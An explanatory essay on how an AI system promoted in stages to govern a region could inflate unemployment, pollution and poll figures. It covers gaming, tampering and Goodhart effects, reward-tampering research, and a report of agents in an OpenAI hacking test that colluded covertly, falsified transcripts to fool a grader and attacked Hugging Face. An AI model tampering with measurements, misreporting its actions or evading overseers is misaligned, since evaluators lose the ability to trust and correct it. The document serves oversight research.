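# How an AI governor could manipulate the statistics, surveys and evaluators that judge it

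## What it means to promote an AI on its measured performance

An AI governor is an AI system that holds authority over public decisions or is a candidate for it. A staged handover is a plan for giving it that authority one step at a time. At first the system advises and human officials decide. Later it acts, but officials can veto what it does. In the end it acts alone. It is promoted to the next stage, with wider authority, when its measured performance meets criteria set in advance, such as a level of unemployment or a score in a poll.

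The case for promoting an AI on its measured performance is that officials can check its reasoning only as far as they can follow it. Past that point, they can either approve a decision and see whether the results are good, or refuse and give up every policy they don't understand. A long record of good results seems to make it somewhat safer to approve such decisions.

A detailed scheme of this kind for a government, with stages and thresholds, is hard to find. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), has described how a handover could happen, but as a danger rather than a plan. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he compared it to hiring something like 100 billion AI employees. Once people have delegated their work to these AIs, they have no other way of getting it done, and the AIs together are strong enough to stop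 them from taking it back. If he is right, the last promotion differs from the earlier ones because people may be unable to demote the AI after a bad result.

### AI systems in government today

The best-known attempt to hand government decisions to an AI skipped the stages. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a virtual "minister" named Diella. According to MercoPress's *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025), Diella was to manage and award all public contracts, which Rama said would make tendering "100% free of corruption". He promised it the final decision on the first day, before it had a track record.

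A year later Diella was doing much less. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reported that Albania's procurement chief described the project as still in development, with its specifications barely finished. *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (ABC Color, 2026), which draws on the same news-agency report, cites an expert who called it a standard electronic service with a human face. That month, Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026).

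On 8 October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a request from 39 opposition lawmakers to annul parts of the presidential decrees behind Diella's appointment. The court held that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, as Albanian Daily News reported in *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). In its full reasoning, published in November, the court treated Diella as a data-processing tool for procurement that cannot act independently; two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). On that reasoning, a good record could never earn Diella any authority, since powers come only from the constitution and the law. The court also wanted public bodies to be able to suspend an AI system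 when someone may have manipulated its data, as Radio Nacional reported in *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin*.

That condition matters in Albania, where prosecutors accuse the director and deputy director of the state agency that built Diella of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. The investigation was still open when IntelliNews published *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development. In 24-ore's *OCCRP*, a summary of the journalistic investigation into the agency, the digital-transformation expert Erjon Curraj says the main question about Diella is who controls its data and who guarantees that the data are sound.

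India has more systems in use and publicises them less. An official factsheet counted 62 prototypes and 20 deployed public-sector AI systems as of August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *India Identifies 762 Government Problem Statements for Potential AI Solutions* (2026). In June 2026 the government also launched an AI-enabled portal that handles internal audits of rural development programmes from planning to reporting, according to Prokerala's *Govt launches AI-enabled rural internal audit portal to strengthen transparency* (2026). So AI is already entering the offices that audit government as well as those that run it. But no AI system in Albania, India or elsewhere has yet gained authority in stages based on its measured performance.

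### The measurement chain

There is no real case to examine, so this example is invented. An AI governor runs employment and clean-air policy for a region of two million people, half of them in the labour force. At present, an elected assembly must approve each of its orders before it takes effect. The governor will gain the power to act without prior approval if it meets three conditions for four quarters in a row and a seven-member panel then agrees. Reported unemployment must be at most 5%, particulate pollution (fine dust and soot in the air) must stay under a limit, and at least 55% of the 1,500 people in a poll must approve of its work.

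The measurement chain is the series of steps from an event to the promotion decision, through the source records, the compiling agency, the survey and the evaluators. For example, a warehouse closes, and a man who worked there signs on at the job centre. His entry in the jobseekers' register is a source record, the first written or electronic trace of an event. An hourly reading from an air monitor is another. The statistical office counts the register on one day each quarter and averages the monitor readings, and a polling firm telephones its 1,500 people. The panel members read the office's tables and the poll before they vote. They are evaluators, meaning that their judgment contributes to the promotion decision.

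The panel at the end of the chain sees a proxy (a measured quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about) rather than the warehouse itself. An error in the register carries through every later step unless somebody checks the register against something else.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) lists ways to make metrics harder to exploit, and the assembly's rule already uses several. Manheim recommends combining measures that can conflict (a region can cut soot by closing factories, but unemployment then rises). He also recommends setting a standard to meet instead of a quantity to maximise, and mixing numbers with human judgment, which is the panel's job. But a standard removes any reason to push unemployment from 4% to 3%, and it makes the step from 5.1% to 5.0% worth a great deal.

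### Improving, gaming and tampering

Suppose the register shows 53,000 people out of work, or 5.3%. The AI governor has to bring that number down by 3,000.

It could pay for courses in welding and nursing, after which 3,000 people find lasting jobs. The outcome improves and the number follows.

The governor could instead hire 3,000 people to sweep parks during the week of the count. They have jobs on the day, so the register is accurate, and the office reports unemployment of 5.0%. A week later they are unemployed again. This is gaming, which means improving the measured result through real actions that do not improve the outcome, while leaving the measuring process intact.

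An AI governor could also mark 3,000 live entries in the register as closed without changing anyone's situation. This is tampering, which means changing the measuring process or its inputs so that the number no longer reflects the world as intended.

An official can catch gaming by reading the register, because its entries are still true and those for the week after the count will show 3,000 people returning. Tampering falsifies the entries, so reading them more carefully won't help much, and the official needs other records of the same people, such as payrolls or benefit claims.

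Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose 4,000 of the 53,000 unemployed people are on full-time training courses, and the AI governor proposes counting them as students, outside the labour force. The argument for this is decent, since someone in the middle of a nursing course is not looking for work. The office agrees and announces the change. Unemployment falls to 49,000 out of 996,000, or 4.9%, and the AI governor passes.

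Whether this is tampering depends on whose intention counts when judging if the number still measures the world "as intended". The new figure may be better for a labour economist who wants to know how many people could start a job now. But the assembly chose 5% with trainees in the count, so for its purpose the change made the test easier to pass. The office could publish the new series and keep the old one for the promotion test, which the AI governor would then fail at 5.3%. It would also help to know whether the system would have proposed the same change even if it had raised the figure, but the assembly cannot observe that.

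### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Writers on statistics described this problem well before AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The idea, now called Goodhart's law, is best known in Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

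Manheim notes that the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have had the idea before Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more heavily decisions rest on a social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. His version is closer to the case of an AI governor because it concerns people who know the rules and respond to them, while Goodhart's concerns a statistical relationship that breaks when the rules change.

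*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, by Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018), later distinguished four kinds of Goodhart effect. In the paper's setting, a regulator has a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and accepts any state of the world in which M is at least some threshold c. In the invented region, the regulator is the assembly. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse.

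A **regressional** error arises when the metric is the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise, because choosing a high M then partly means choosing good luck. If 53% of the region really approve of the AI governor, a random poll of 1,500 people will still show 55% or more about 6% of the time. Every inexact metric has this problem, but repeated measurement reduces it. The chance that four independent polls would all show at least 55% is less than 1 in 50,000.

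**Extremal.** A relationship that held in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can tolerate. In the region, a fall in unemployment from 9% to 6% may always have coincided with households becoming better off, but a fall to 2% might mean that people are taking any work they can get.

**Causal.** The regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A wind farm sited using a model of wind speeds can slow the wind enough to make the model wrong. Likewise, the assembly might in good faith plant hedges around every air monitor, which would lower the readings without changing the air two streets away.

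**Adversarial.** An agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the collapse. This kind has two main forms.

In one form, the "cobra effect", the regulator creates the problem with an incentive. (The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.) The agent adds the regulator's metric to its existing goal, then searches for a cause of the metric that the regulator had not observed or had treated as fixed. A promotion rule has this effect on an AI governor that values promotion. The assembly treated the definition of a jobseeker and the calibration of the monitors as fixed when it wrote its rule, but the rule gives the governor a reason to adjust both.

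The other form needs no incentive. The regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is everything else that moves the number. The agent picks its own metric, M_A = G_A · X, where G_A is the agent's goal. When X averages zero and is independent of G_A, a high M_A is no evidence of a high G_A across all states, because two negative numbers also multiply to a positive one. But the regulator keeps only states with a high M_R, and those tend to have a positive X. Among those states, a high M_A does go with a high G_A, so the regulator's own selection helps the agent pursue its goal.

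The adversarial kind matters in a staged handover because the AI being judged can change the error in the measure. Longer records reduce the effect of luck, data from unusual years help with extremes, and a better causal model would have shown the assembly the problem with the hedges. But these repairs work only if nobody responds to them by shifting the gap between the number and the outcome. An AI governor that gains from promotion can look for whatever gap remains, using any of the other three mechanisms. Four good polls are therefore unlikely to be luck, but the AI may still have produced them by working out which people answer the telephone.

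The kind of effect also depends on who alters the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of a teacher who alters test scores. The effect is causal if the teacher is the regulator, because the teacher is spoiling their own measure, and adversarial if somebody else is judging the teacher. An AI governor is in both positions at once, since it regulates the region and the assembly judges it by the region's numbers. Neither effect requires malice, only that the system's goals differ from the assembly's.

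### Reported and real improvement

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) extends the worry from one measure to a whole society. It argues that trial and error is powerful for any goal that people can measure easily over a short time. Someone can test a hundred ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep those that work. It is harder to use trial and error to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes the search for effective strategies much faster, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue easily measured goals and how well they can pursue other goals. Christiano's examples include reducing reported crimes versus reducing crime, and raising reported life satisfaction versus making life better.

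He expects the proxies to work for a while and then stop tracking what they were meant to measure. Law enforcement, for example, reduces complaints and increases people's reported sense of security, at first by doing its job and eventually by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. People notice such problems early on and correct the measures, until the system becomes too complex for them to fix. There may be no single moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer for a time.

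The second half of the essay argues that some AI systems might seek influence for its own sake, and that they would do well in training because good performance is a route to influence. Giving more influence to systems that "seem nice and straightforward" then makes seeming nice the best strategy for getting it. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. The essay argues from incentives and reports no experiments.

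It also leaves open how soon tampering would follow gaming. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman quoted an earlier text by Christiano, in which an AI satisfies its overseers by controlling what reaches the sensors because that is easier than making the world good. Christiano replied that he thought people would most likely solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even if they failed, he expected them to prevent the most blatant failures, such as compromised sensors, for "a long subjective time", with a great deal happening first. Most ways of corrupting a sensor involve intermediate steps, and a weaker AI could spot signs of them and lower the system's score. Christiano agreed that an AI takeover would still follow soon in objective time, perhaps on the order of a year, mostly because AI progress would by then be so fast. Shulman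 doubted that the middle ground would last. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to undo the manipulation, and people who could no longer do so to lose nearly all control.

In his reply, Christiano assumes that someone has assigned the weaker AI to keep watch. In the invented region, this would require a second system with access to the register's edit history and the monitors' calibration files, but the assembly's rule doesn't provide for one.

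## Why a system seeking promotion gains by changing the measurement

An AI governor can have a reason to alter the jobseekers' register even if nobody designed it to cheat. Whether it has one depends on what connects its decisions to its promotion. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use causal influence diagrams to analyse incentives of this kind in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses actions to maximise a numerical reward.

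### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. A square node stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for the quantity it maximises, and a circle for anything else that can vary. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

In this framework, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the agent's reward. Both links have to exist, so influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing the same way) from the agent's decision to its reward.

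In the diagram for the invented region, the square represents the AI governor's orders and the diamond represents its promotion. The assembly's intended path runs from the orders to the number of people in work, then to the register, the unemployment rate, the panel's vote and the promotion. If the governor can also write to the register, another arrow runs directly from its orders to the register, bypassing the number of people in work. Its proposals about who counts as a jobseeker add a third path, from the orders to the definition of a jobseeker and then to the unemployment rate.

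Rain also affects the result, because it washes soot out of the air and lowers the monitors' readings. But the governor can't influence the rain, so making it rain can't be an instrumental goal unless the assembly gives it the means, such as cloud-seeding aircraft.

A diagram can prove that an incentive is absent, but not that one exists. An arrow means that one thing can depend on another, but in practice it may not. For example, the panel may never open the written commentary that the governor sends it every quarter. Or unemployment may already be 4.2%, in which case closing another 3,000 entries gains the governor nothing under a 5% rule, even though the diagram has the same arrows.

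The proof of absence also depends on the diagram including every arrow. Suppose the assembly leaves out the arrow from the governor to the register because the governor has no password. If the clerk who has the password follows the governor's advice on which entries look like duplicates, the governor can still influence the register, so the arrow belongs in the diagram.

### Changing the criteria and changing the data

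Everitt and colleagues divide tampering by what the agent changes. The reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a reward. An agent can rewrite that program, interfere with how people update it, or feed it false information.

They illustrate both with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, where its designers want diamonds. In one version, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks at first. Visiting the human user's square corrects it, but visiting two other squares switches the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between minus one and plus one. An agent that maximises its observed reward sets both to plus one and collects everything. In another version, the reward depends on what the agent's camera shows, and visiting one square sticks a picture of a diamond over part of the lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering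 its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

In a staged handover, the promotion criteria serve as the reward function. An AI governor can change the criteria by persuading the assembly to raise the unemployment limit to 5.5%, or by keeping the correction of a faulty rule off the agenda. The inputs are the register entries, monitor readings and telephone interviews, and the governor can change these too, for example by closing live entries in the register.

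The definition of a jobseeker belongs with the inputs rather than the criteria because it determines how the region's people are turned into a number. A reward function takes a definite string of data, so anyone can try it on test cases. An official can check in a minute that the rule passes 4.9% and fails 5.1%. Nobody can run a test region of two million people through the register to see what rate comes out, so a change in how the register counts jobseekers is harder to find.

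An agent has less incentive to corrupt the inputs when it needs the same information to do its job. An AI governor that plans its training courses from the register would lose track of who is unemployed if it falsified the entries. But if it has its own payroll data and only the panel relies on the register, it can falsify the entries without harming its planning. Giving the governor better private data than its evaluators have may improve policy, but it also gives the governor less reason not to falsify theirs.

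### What an inflated number still tells the evaluator

An evaluator who expects some inflation can mark the number down. Economists have studied how informative the discounted number is, at first for human employees. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, considers an employee who has no bonus scheme but whose future wage depends on how able the employer thinks they are. Today's performance affects that opinion, so the employee has a reason to improve their performance through actions the employer cannot see. An AI governor is in a similar position, since a good quarter improves only its reputation with the panel.

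Holmstrom found that such career motives can be beneficial or harmful, depending on how well the person's interests align with the firm's. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in the model and reported that the results stay qualitatively the same. Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2005) tested the model's central mechanism, signal jamming, on people in a laboratory and found that it works.

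A simplified example with made-up numbers shows the mechanism. The panel receives a single report,

y = θ + m + ε,

where θ is the AI governor's true quality, m is the amount by which manipulation raises the report, and ε is noise. The panel sees only the total. The AI values a one-unit rise in its estimated quality at s, which stands for the stakes. Manipulation costs it m²/(2γ), where γ is its skill at manipulating, so a more skilful system pays less for the same inflation and each extra unit costs more than the last.

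Suppose the panel raises its estimate of quality by b for each extra unit in the report. One more unit of manipulation then brings the AI a benefit of sb and a loss of m/γ. The AI increases manipulation until the two are equal, which gives m = sbγ.

If the panel knows γ, it can work out m and subtract it. Let true quality have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise a standard deviation of 0.5. The best weight on the report is then 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80. With s = 10 and γ = 0.5, the AI inflates its report by 4 units, four times the standard deviation of true quality. The panel subtracts 4 and is as well informed as it would be without manipulation. The AI gains nothing by inflating its report, but it would do worse by reporting honestly, because the panel would still subtract 4 units and put its quality 3.2 units too low.

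Subtraction stops working when γ differs between systems and the panel does not know which kind it has. The panel can take off the average inflation, but the differences around that average act as extra noise. If quality, skill and noise are independent, the best weight becomes

b = σθ² / (σθ² + s²b²σγ² + σε²),

where each σ is a standard deviation. The weight appears on both sides because the panel's trust in the report encourages the manipulation that makes it less trustworthy. In this model b is also the share of the report's variation that comes from true quality. The outcome depends on the stakes multiplied by the spread of skill, sσγ:

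| sσγ | Weight b | Variation due to true quality | Due to manipulating skill | Due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 61% | 23% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.39 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 20% | 75% | 5% |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.) The panel in the last row is right on average because it discounts the report correctly, but it can hardly tell a good governor from a skilful manipulator. It could subtract a known bias of any size. But when it doesn't know how skilled the governor is at manipulation and the stakes are high, the report loses information that the panel cannot recover from it.

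*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) derives this pattern in a more general model. Its agents differ in their gaming ability and in their "natural action", what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it. As the stakes rise, behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. In the model, showing the agents' actions to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. If three neighbouring regions used the quarterly report that the first assembly relies on to decide whether to hire the AI governor, the stakes s would rise and the assembly would learn less from the report.

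The stakes also rise as a handover proceeds, because permanent permission to act alone is presumably worth more to an AI governor than permission to issue orders that officials can veto. If its skill at manipulation remains as uncertain as before, its report will be least informative for the last promotion, when a mistake would be hardest to reverse.

### Giving the report less weight

The panel could reduce the incentive by promising to give the report less weight. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that a decision-maker who can commit to a rule in advance should give manipulable data less weight than the data seem to justify. In one of their examples, with no noise and a product of stakes and spread of skill equal to 1, the weight settles at 0.68 if the decision-maker keeps adjusting it to the latest data, but the best weight to commit to is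 0.59.

Cutting the weight slightly from 0.68 makes the decision-maker's use of the data only a little worse, because 0.68 was the best weight for the data as they stood. The same cut reduces manipulation, which makes the data more informative straight away. But once the agents have responded to the lower weight, the best weight for their data would be 0.74, so the decision-maker has to keep the promise of a lower weight even when the evidence supports a higher one.

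The gain in the simplified example is small. At sσγ = 10, the best commitment lowers the panel's weight from 0.20 to 0.16 and the average squared error of its estimate from 0.80 to 0.78. With no report, the error would be 1. Frankel and Kartik show that commitment can help far more in some cases where the best agents are the worst at gaming, but the panel would need some reason to think its candidates are like that.

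In Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019), an intermediary is responsible for keeping the promise. It observes several features of an agent and passes on one score. The most accurate scoring rule underweights some features to deter distortion and overweights others to keep the score correct on average. In the region, the statistical office could publish only a combined index and withhold the separate figures. The panel could then no longer go back on its promise about the register, but it would have to trust the office.

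Evidence from Brazil suggests that higher stakes don't always ruin a measure. *Stakes and Signals* reports a natural experiment in which similar students took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes check on their school or as an admission exam for the country's top universities. The score gap between high-income and low-income students was wider on the high-stakes exam, as one would expect if wealthy students prepared for it. Yet the higher stakes made the scores more informative about how students later did at college.

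The signal model allows this result if gaming skill and true quality are positively correlated. At very high stakes the report measures almost nothing but gaming skill, so it is about as informative about quality as gaming skill is. Students who prepare well for an exam may also do well at university. Similarly, the general capability that helps an AI governor find an unguarded database may also help it run employment policy. But the panel also needs to know how the system will use its capability, and a talent for falsifying registers suggests that it may misuse it.

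### Selection without intent

Selection can favour manipulators even if no candidate wants or plans for promotion. Suppose the region tries out 100 systems and keeps the one with the best report. Training has left the systems with different habits, some of which happen to inflate the report. One system, for example, closes a jobseeker's register entry whenever they miss a phone call.

Suppose true quality varies between the systems with a standard deviation of 1, inflation with 0.8 and noise with 0.5, all independent and normally distributed. On average, the winner will be 1.8 units better than the typical candidate, while a perfect measure would have picked one 2.5 units better. The winner's report will also contain about 1.2 units more inflation than the typical candidate's, which puts its inflation above that of roughly nine in ten candidates.

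How extreme the inflation can get determines whether harder selection makes matters worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies what happens to the goal, with no adversary present, when selection keeps only higher and higher values of the proxy. If the goal and the discrepancy between goal and proxy are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected cases falls towards zero. The paper therefore calls the effect benign. In the region, choosing from 10,000 systems instead of 100 would raise the winner's expected quality from 1.8 to 2.8 units above the average.

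The outcome is much worse in the other case, where the discrepancy has a heavy tail (enormous values are rare but not negligible) and large discrepancies tend to come with low values of the goal. As the threshold for the proxy rises, the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum. With one choice of tail, doubling an already high threshold cuts that expected value to about a quarter.

Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed this case, so it isn't evidence of how often real measures behave this way, and they call for empirical work on that. Tampering could plausibly fit the case, though. Training courses can reduce unemployment only so much in a year, but a system that automatically closes entries on the unemployment register can lower the count to any figure without an employment policy that works.

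This also limits what officials can learn by searching a system's plans for an intention to cheat. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to exploit an instrumental goal, since agents often become competent at something before they understand it. The system that closes entries after a missed call may not represent the fact that doing so helps it win a competition.

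### Would an aligned system tamper?

The assembly wants accurate figures, and an aligned system wants what the assembly wants, so it might seem to have no reason to alter the register.

The "direct learning agents" described by Everitt and colleagues come close to this picture. Such an agent tries to maximise the reward function its users intend, and treats whatever they tell it as evidence of what that function is. Under certain assumptions, its only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. On the grid with the rocks and diamonds, it goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect. Such an agent might still interrogate people forcefully to get more information.

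A promotion decision breaks one of the assumptions, that the data from users do not themselves change the state of the world. The panel's verdict does change it, because a yes vote changes who governs two million people. If the diagram had the region's welfare in the diamond instead of the promotion, a path would still run from the governor's orders to the register, the vote and the wider authority, and from there through later policies to people's welfare.

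Suppose an honest count gives 5.1% in the fourth quarter because a foreign customer has stopped buying from the region's largest factory. A well-meaning AI governor may believe, perhaps correctly, that it makes better decisions than the assembly. It could conclude that closing 1,000 entries would harm almost nobody and would let it do a great deal of good for years. The stakes s in the signal model can be unselfish, consisting of all the good the AI expects to do once promoted.

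A defender of the objection can answer that such a system is not aligned. People want to decide for themselves who governs them, and an AI that understood this would accept failing at 5.1%. This seems right as an account of what the assembly should want. But it is a demanding standard, because the system has to put people's right to decide above its own estimate of their welfare, even when that estimate is correct. It also gives the assembly no reason to do without safeguards. The assembly is using the measured record to find out whether it can trust the system, and if it already knew that the system met this standard, it would need the record much less.

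The benevolent motive is also strongest in AI governors that overestimate their own policies, because they expect more good to come from being promoted. A well-meaning governor with bad policies may therefore have an especially inflated record.

Scrupulous systems can lose out as well. In the signal model, such a system behaves as though it were almost unable to manipulate its reports, with γ close to zero. If half the candidates are scrupulous and half are not, the panel faces a wide spread of γ and will subtract the average inflation from every report. This marks down the scrupulous systems for manipulation they never committed, while the others keep part of their advantage. The panel could return to the weight of 0.80 only if it knew that *all* its candidates were scrupulous.

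### Designs that remove the incentive

Officials can guard the register with passwords and isolation, but Everitt and colleagues do not expect such defences to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. They instead look for ways to design agents that have no reason to tamper with the measurement.

In one design, current-reward-function optimisation, the agent judges every possible future by the reward function it has now. An AI governor built this way would assess all its plans by the present 5% rule, even plans that involved persuading the assembly to change it to 5.5%, so it would gain nothing from the looser rule.

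A governor that foresees that a new rule would change its own later behaviour has a reason to protect the old rule, even from a proper correction by the assembly. On the grid, an agent like this avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that plans as if it would always follow its present reward function. This agent neither avoids the user nor touches the squares that flip the rewards, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

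The remedy works only if rewards depend solely on the state of the world and the reward function does not affect that state. A promotion rule fails the second condition because it helps determine who runs the region. An AI governor that cares about what happens to the region can therefore have a reason to change the rule, even though it judges the results by its current reward function.

Another design has the agent pursue the reward function that users would have ended up with if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. An AI governor would then pursue the criteria that the assembly would have adopted if the governor had only answered questions. It would gain nothing by lobbying for easier criteria, because the imagined history contains no lobbying. But the governor has to be able to learn how the assembly revises its rules, and the revision process has to work the same way in the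 real and imagined histories. The governor may also ignore a good amendment that the assembly would not have made in the imagined history.

Neither design stops an agent from falsifying data. Even with the 5% rule fixed forever, closing entries still lowers the reported rate. Everitt and colleagues discuss rewarding the agent according to its own beliefs about the world instead of what its sensors show. A governor that had closed 3,000 live entries would still believe that those 3,000 people were out of work, so its reward would not improve. For this to work, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs accurately, and the agent's observations must at least sometimes reveal the truth. Asking the governor what it believes would not be enough, because it could falsify its answer too.

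*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world for testing whether a given design leads an agent to tamper with its feedback. In one task, the agent collects apples, and its feedback is stored in physical blocks that it can push. In the main version, the reward is the difference in position between a base block and an offset block. If the agent pushes the offset block, the next update puts it back, but pushing the base block makes every later reading wrong, because the updates still place the offset block relative to the base block's old position. Falsifying register entries for a single quarter is like pushing the offset block, while setting an air monitor to read too low is like pushing the base block.

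REALab's designers can compare the feedback with a true score that the agent cannot change, but the assembly has no way to make that comparison. The REALab report describes the platform and leaves extensive experiments for later, so it offers a way to test agent designs more than evidence that any of them works.

The platform also lets an agent ask for feedback on an action it is not taking, and decoupled approval uses this feature. Each day, the AI governor draws two proposals independently from the options it is considering. It carries out one and asks the panel to rate the other. The rating changes only how often the governor will choose the rated proposal.

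Suppose a proposal the system carried out misleads the panel into approving everything more readily. The extra approval goes to whichever proposal the panel is rating at the time, so the earlier proposal gets no credit for misleading the panel. This assumes that the deception raises all ratings by the same amount. If it made the panel especially fond of deceptive proposals, the incentive to deceive would return. The panel also has to judge proposals before it sees their results. Officials often cannot do this, which was the appeal of basing promotion on measured performance.

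A path-specific objective applies the causal diagram more directly. Designers mark certain paths as off limits and train the agent only on the effects its actions have through the others. The AI governor would get credit for people finding work, but the calculation would treat the register as if the governor had never interfered with it. The designers need a diagram with no missing paths, and they have to estimate what would have happened along each one, which is very hard for a regional economy. An agent trained this way gains nothing by corrupting the register, but it may still damage it by accident because it has no incentive to protect it.

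All of these designs concern what an agent's objective encourages. Everitt and colleagues set aside the separate possibility that a learned system ends up pursuing something other than the objective it was trained on. If that happened, an AI governor could seek promotion even though its designers had removed every reward for it. The assembly would therefore need evidence about how the trained system behaves as well as a description of its design.

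## What AI agents have done to the programs that score them

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill, and hundreds of them worked together to deceive the program that would score them. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known weakness, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. An automated scorer then passes or fails the agent.

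*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what AI agents did at OpenAI from 8 to 13 July. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board during those six days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

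Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they expected a second check, in which an AI model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. Most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the Hugging Face attack was about getting past this check. Some agents tried to replace the target software with an easier version. Others tried to interfere with the grading or change the record of their own actions.

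The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort. An AI model sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining it, and 97 of them wanted information about the scorer or access to it. (The investigators did not check this sorting closely.)

At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in altering their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think this figure is too low, because looser criteria that also counted some other tampering with the scorer gave about 50%. Fewer agents succeeded: at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (about 7%) contained entries that misreported what the agent did or what happened as a result.

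The investigators found false entries, but all were small, obvious trials, and they could have missed subtler ones. They saw no agent succeed in erasing an earlier entry, and by 13 July the group had found no general way to fool the scorer it imagined.

A transcript is a source record, like an entry in the jobseekers' register. The investigators later relied mainly on these transcripts to study the agents, some of which had falsified part of that record.

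### How far the evidence goes

ExploitGym's developers estimate that roughly 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because nobody can break into the target through the specified weakness. An agent with an impossible task fails unless it cheats, so the incident is weak evidence of how often agents cheat when they could succeed honestly. But an assembly can also unknowingly set an AI governor an impossible task. If a recession makes a 5% unemployment target unreachable, an honest governor will miss it however good its policies are.

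The agents were also wrong about how OpenAI would score them. They got the idea of a second check from the published paper on ExploitGym, and spent days preparing to deceive a model that they thought would read their transcripts. OpenAI had no such model, so any agent could have passed by handing in the flag it had worked out. The agents took an interest in falsifying their transcripts because they expected somebody to check them, which shows a problem with adding auditors to a measurement chain. An audit of the register may deter an AI governor from closing live entries, but it also gives the governor a reason to falsify whatever the auditor will read.

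In every case the investigators saw, an agent that reasoned about changing its transcript had the stated aim of getting past the automated scorer, not deceiving people. A search for attempts to hide from humans found only rare, weak examples. One agent vetoed another's proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

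Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. The assembly therefore could not count on one agent in an AI governor's office to report another.

The agents stood to gain only a pass on a test, not any authority. About 95% of those in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cybersecurity safeguards were switched off for the test. A staged handover would involve different models and stakes. In the signal model above, higher stakes lead to more manipulation, but nobody has measured whether that holds for these agents.

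The investigation depended on AI and on OpenAI. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read much of them. They caught it making errors, expect that they missed others, and could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. OpenAI defined the period they studied, supplied the data and could redact anything that was not public. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They also admit that they considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

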